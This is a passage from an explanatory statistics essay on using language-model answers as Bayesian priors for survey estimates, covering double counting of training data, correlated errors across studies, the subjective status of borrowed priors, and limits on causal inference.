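If, after a failure, the office chose a new prior centred near 67% and updated it on the same 30 answers, it would use those answers twice. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes how to avoid a similar problem by making predictions from one part of the data and testing them on another. The office could likewise use the pilot to choose its new prior and update that prior only on later interviews.

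### Counting a survey twice

A language model can cause the same mistake without the analyst noticing. Suppose a published survey found that 300 of 1,000 people supported compulsory vaccination, and the model learned this result in training. The model gives a Beta(300,700) prior. The analyst then downloads the survey and updates on it, which produces a Beta(600,1400) posterior. This is as narrow as if 2,000 people had answered, although only 1,000 did.

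The correct standard error is 1.45 points, but the posterior's is 1.02, too small by a factor of √2. A 95% interval computed from the smaller figure would contain the true share only about 83% of the time. The estimate itself stays at 30%, so the result looks unremarkable. But if the analyst adds other evidence, the old survey gets too much weight. If a new survey of 500 people finds 40% support, the combined estimate should be 33.3%, but counting the old survey twice gives 32%.

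How much harm this does depends on the weight of the prior. If the office had given the model the weight of 23 respondents, the posterior would have an apparent sample size of at most 1,023 instead of 1,000, and the standard error would be about 1% too small. Setting the weight from past accuracy therefore removes most of the problem, provided the model had not memorised the past questions too.

Using the data to set the prior's weight makes the problem worse, because a prior that already contains the data agrees with them perfectly. If a robust mixture starts with 50% of its weight on the Beta(300,700) prior and 50% on a flat one, updating on the same survey raises the first prior's weight to 95%. The prior predictive check would not detect the problem either. Zou and Liu warn of a related weakness in these methods, which give high weight to a prior that is biased in the same direction as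 the data.

Detecting the overlap is difficult, even for the few open models whose training text researchers can search. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses an index that counts exact copies of a sentence in the text used to train the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. The count is a minimum, because the index misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks and leaves out the last stage of OLMo-2's training. A match can show that a survey report was in the training text, but the report may have been there even if the count is zero. The training text might also include a news story that gives the result in other words. Even if the report was there, the model may not have retained the number.

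Preventing double counting is easier. Interviews conducted after the model's training can't be in its prior, as long as the model has no web access and the office allows for errors in the declared cutoff. The model may have learned from older surveys of the same population, but those are different data and a legitimate source for a prior. The office must also not update a prior on data it showed the model when asking for that prior. It could show the model the results of 20 of its 50 interviews and update on the other 30.

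If the office can't rule out an overlap with a published survey, it can calculate the result with and without the prior. With a prior worth 23 respondents, the correct weight lies between 1,000, if everything the model contributed came from that survey, and 1,023, if none of it did. With a prior worth 345, Claude Fable 5.2's weight on the General Social Survey, the range would be 1,000 to 1,345, and the uncertainty about overlap would matter more.

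### Many studies with the same prior

Separate studies that take their priors from the same model can also have related errors. Suppose several teams each interview 50 people to estimate a share whose true value is 60%. All of them use the same model's answer as a prior and give it the correct weight of 23 respondents, which reduces each team's typical error from 6.9 to 5.7 percentage points. A reviewer then averages their estimates and assumes that their errors are unrelated.

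As in the village example, averaging the estimates cancels the sampling errors but not the model's error. Each estimate gives the model 23/73 of the weight, so about 3.2 points of its 10-point error remain however many studies the reviewer includes.

| Studies | Typical error the reviewer would state | Actual typical error | Typical error of the interviews alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 6.9 points |
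| 5 | 2.6 points | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |

With three or more studies, the average is less accurate than if no team had used the model. With 20 studies, the reviewer's 95% interval contains the true share only about 54% of the time. Each team used the prior as well as possible for its own study, and both problems come entirely from combining their estimates.

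The reviewer should combine the interviews first and apply the prior once, which gives a typical error of 1.5 points for 20 studies. This is possible only if each team publishes its raw counts or its prior as well as its final estimate. For example, subtracting the parameters of a Beta(12,28) prior from those of a Beta(32,38) posterior gives 20 yes and 10 no answers.

Using different models would help only a little if their errors are as similar as the earlier tests found. The problem could also grow over time. If the teams' estimates enter the next model's training text, its prior will contain the old model's error, and 20 studies will appear to confirm that error.

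### Whose belief a borrowed prior is

Statisticians disagree about what a prior has to be. On the subjective view, it expresses the analyst's degree of belief. Riegler and colleagues note that in a pure Bayesian framework, a prior isn't wrong merely because the data differ from it. Some statisticians conclude that a sincere subjective prior needs no check, because the analyst might keep it even if it conflicts with the data. Evans and Moshonov reply that a conflict is still worth knowing about, particularly when other people will use the results. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) treats the investigator's choices of prior and statistical model as equally subjective, and describes ways to check both against data.

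A prior from a language model doesn't fit the subjective view well. The office's staff didn't believe the 30% figure before they asked, and they may not believe it now. The fit is better when the model only translates a person's belief, as in Huang's work. In a coin example from *LLM-Prior*, a user's description led to a prior with the weight of 20 earlier flips. The user can check whether that prior is what they meant, but nobody at the office can check the 30% this way.

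The belief could be considered the model's own, learned from an enormous amount of evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, examines how far this learning resembles Bayesian learning. Small models trained on controlled tasks can make predictions close to the exact Bayesian ones, but this doesn't show that training is itself Bayesian updating.

A posterior is trustworthy only if the analysis counts each piece of evidence once and gives it the right weight. Language-model training does not ensure this. If one survey appears in a thousand news stories and a better one appears in a single report, the model may give the first far more influence. Its prior may therefore count some evidence more than once before the analyst adds any data.

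The evidence-based alternative is to treat the 30% as a measurement, as in the supra-Bayesian approach, and use the model's past errors to decide what that estimate implies. The resulting prior is the office's own belief, which the office can defend by pointing to the model's record, without having to decide whether a language model has beliefs. This seems better for public decisions, although it requires past questions that resemble the new one.

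According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance asks companies that use Bayesian methods in clinical trials to show that their conclusions hold under other priors. If a treatment looks effective even under a sceptical prior, it matters much less whose belief the original prior expressed. An office with no interviews can't pass this test, because without data its estimate is the same as whichever prior it uses.

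### Whether wrong shares imply wrong effects

Plečko and colleagues argue that language models' poor knowledge of population shares also limits what they can contribute on questions of cause and effect. They use a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. Its first layer covers what people observe, such as how many readers of a leaflet support vaccination. The second covers interventions, such as how support would change if the office sent everyone the leaflet. The third covers what would have happened to particular people under different circumstances.

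Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that information from one layer is almost never enough to answer questions at a higher layer. People who read the leaflet may have supported vaccination already, so the first layer can't show the leaflet's effect. Plečko and colleagues add that causal assumptions, such as a diagram of what affects what, are not enough without the observed distribution. They conclude that if a model's distribution differs from the true one, nobody can guarantee that its causal answers are correct.

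This is correct, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that the answers are wrong. Every survey estimate differs somewhat from the true distribution, so no analysis of real data would have the guarantee either. The size of the resulting error matters more. Suppose a message raises support by 6 points among older adults and 2 among younger ones, and each group is half the population, so the average effect is 4 points. A model that gets both effects right but puts the older share at 70%, which is 20 points too high, would estimate an average effect of 4.8, which is only 0.8 points too high.

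A model can also learn an effect without working it out from observed shares. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, points out that randomized trials can measure the effects of interventions directly. A model trained on the results of such a trial could report that a message raised support by 5 points while being badly wrong about the level of support. The higher layers of the scheme contain the lower ones, since doing nothing is one possible intervention. If a model lacks knowledge of the shares, its knowledge of interventions is therefore incomplete, but it may still be right about particular effects.

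Researchers differ somewhat on how much causal knowledge models get from text. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that they absorb a great deal because scientific writing contains many claims about interventions. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, conjecture that models succeed by reciting causal facts from their training data. Recitation can be good enough for a prior when someone has measured the effect, but it doesn't help with an intervention that nobody has studied.

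Exposure to experimental results doesn't guarantee that a model learns from them either. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained models on artificial worlds in which two variables were negatively correlated even though increasing one increased the other. The proportion of experimental data rose from zero to 100% in six steps. The models' score for getting the direction of the effect right was 0.5 with no experimental data, fell as low as 0.2 at intermediate proportions, and was 0.4 when all the data was experimental. These results count against the idea that adding trial reports to training text will reliably improve causal answers, though real text also contains explanations that these worlds may have lacked.

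Plečko and colleagues specifically question the work of De Bartolomeis and colleagues, who use language models to make randomized experiments more precise. This criticism is mostly misplaced. The method has models predict how each participant would answer with and without the treatment, then corrects the predictions with the participants' real answers. With equal groups, the estimate is essentially

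(average predicted effect) + (average error in the treatment group) − (average error in the control group),

where each error is the real answer minus the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a message raises support by 12 points. Real answers are 5 points below the predictions in the treatment group and 3 points above them in the control group. The estimate is 12 − 5 − 3, or 4 points. Random assignment makes this valid however biased the predictions are.

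De Bartolomeis and colleagues average several such estimates, including one that uses no language model, with weights chosen to minimise the variance. In large experiments, their average is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the standard method's estimate. In tests with samples of 75 people, it matched the standard method's precision with up to 20% fewer participants. The guarantee doesn't cover samples this small, and 75 people are few for choosing the weights, but poor predictions mainly reduce precision. The objection is much stronger when there is no experiment and the office takes the 12 points as its answer.
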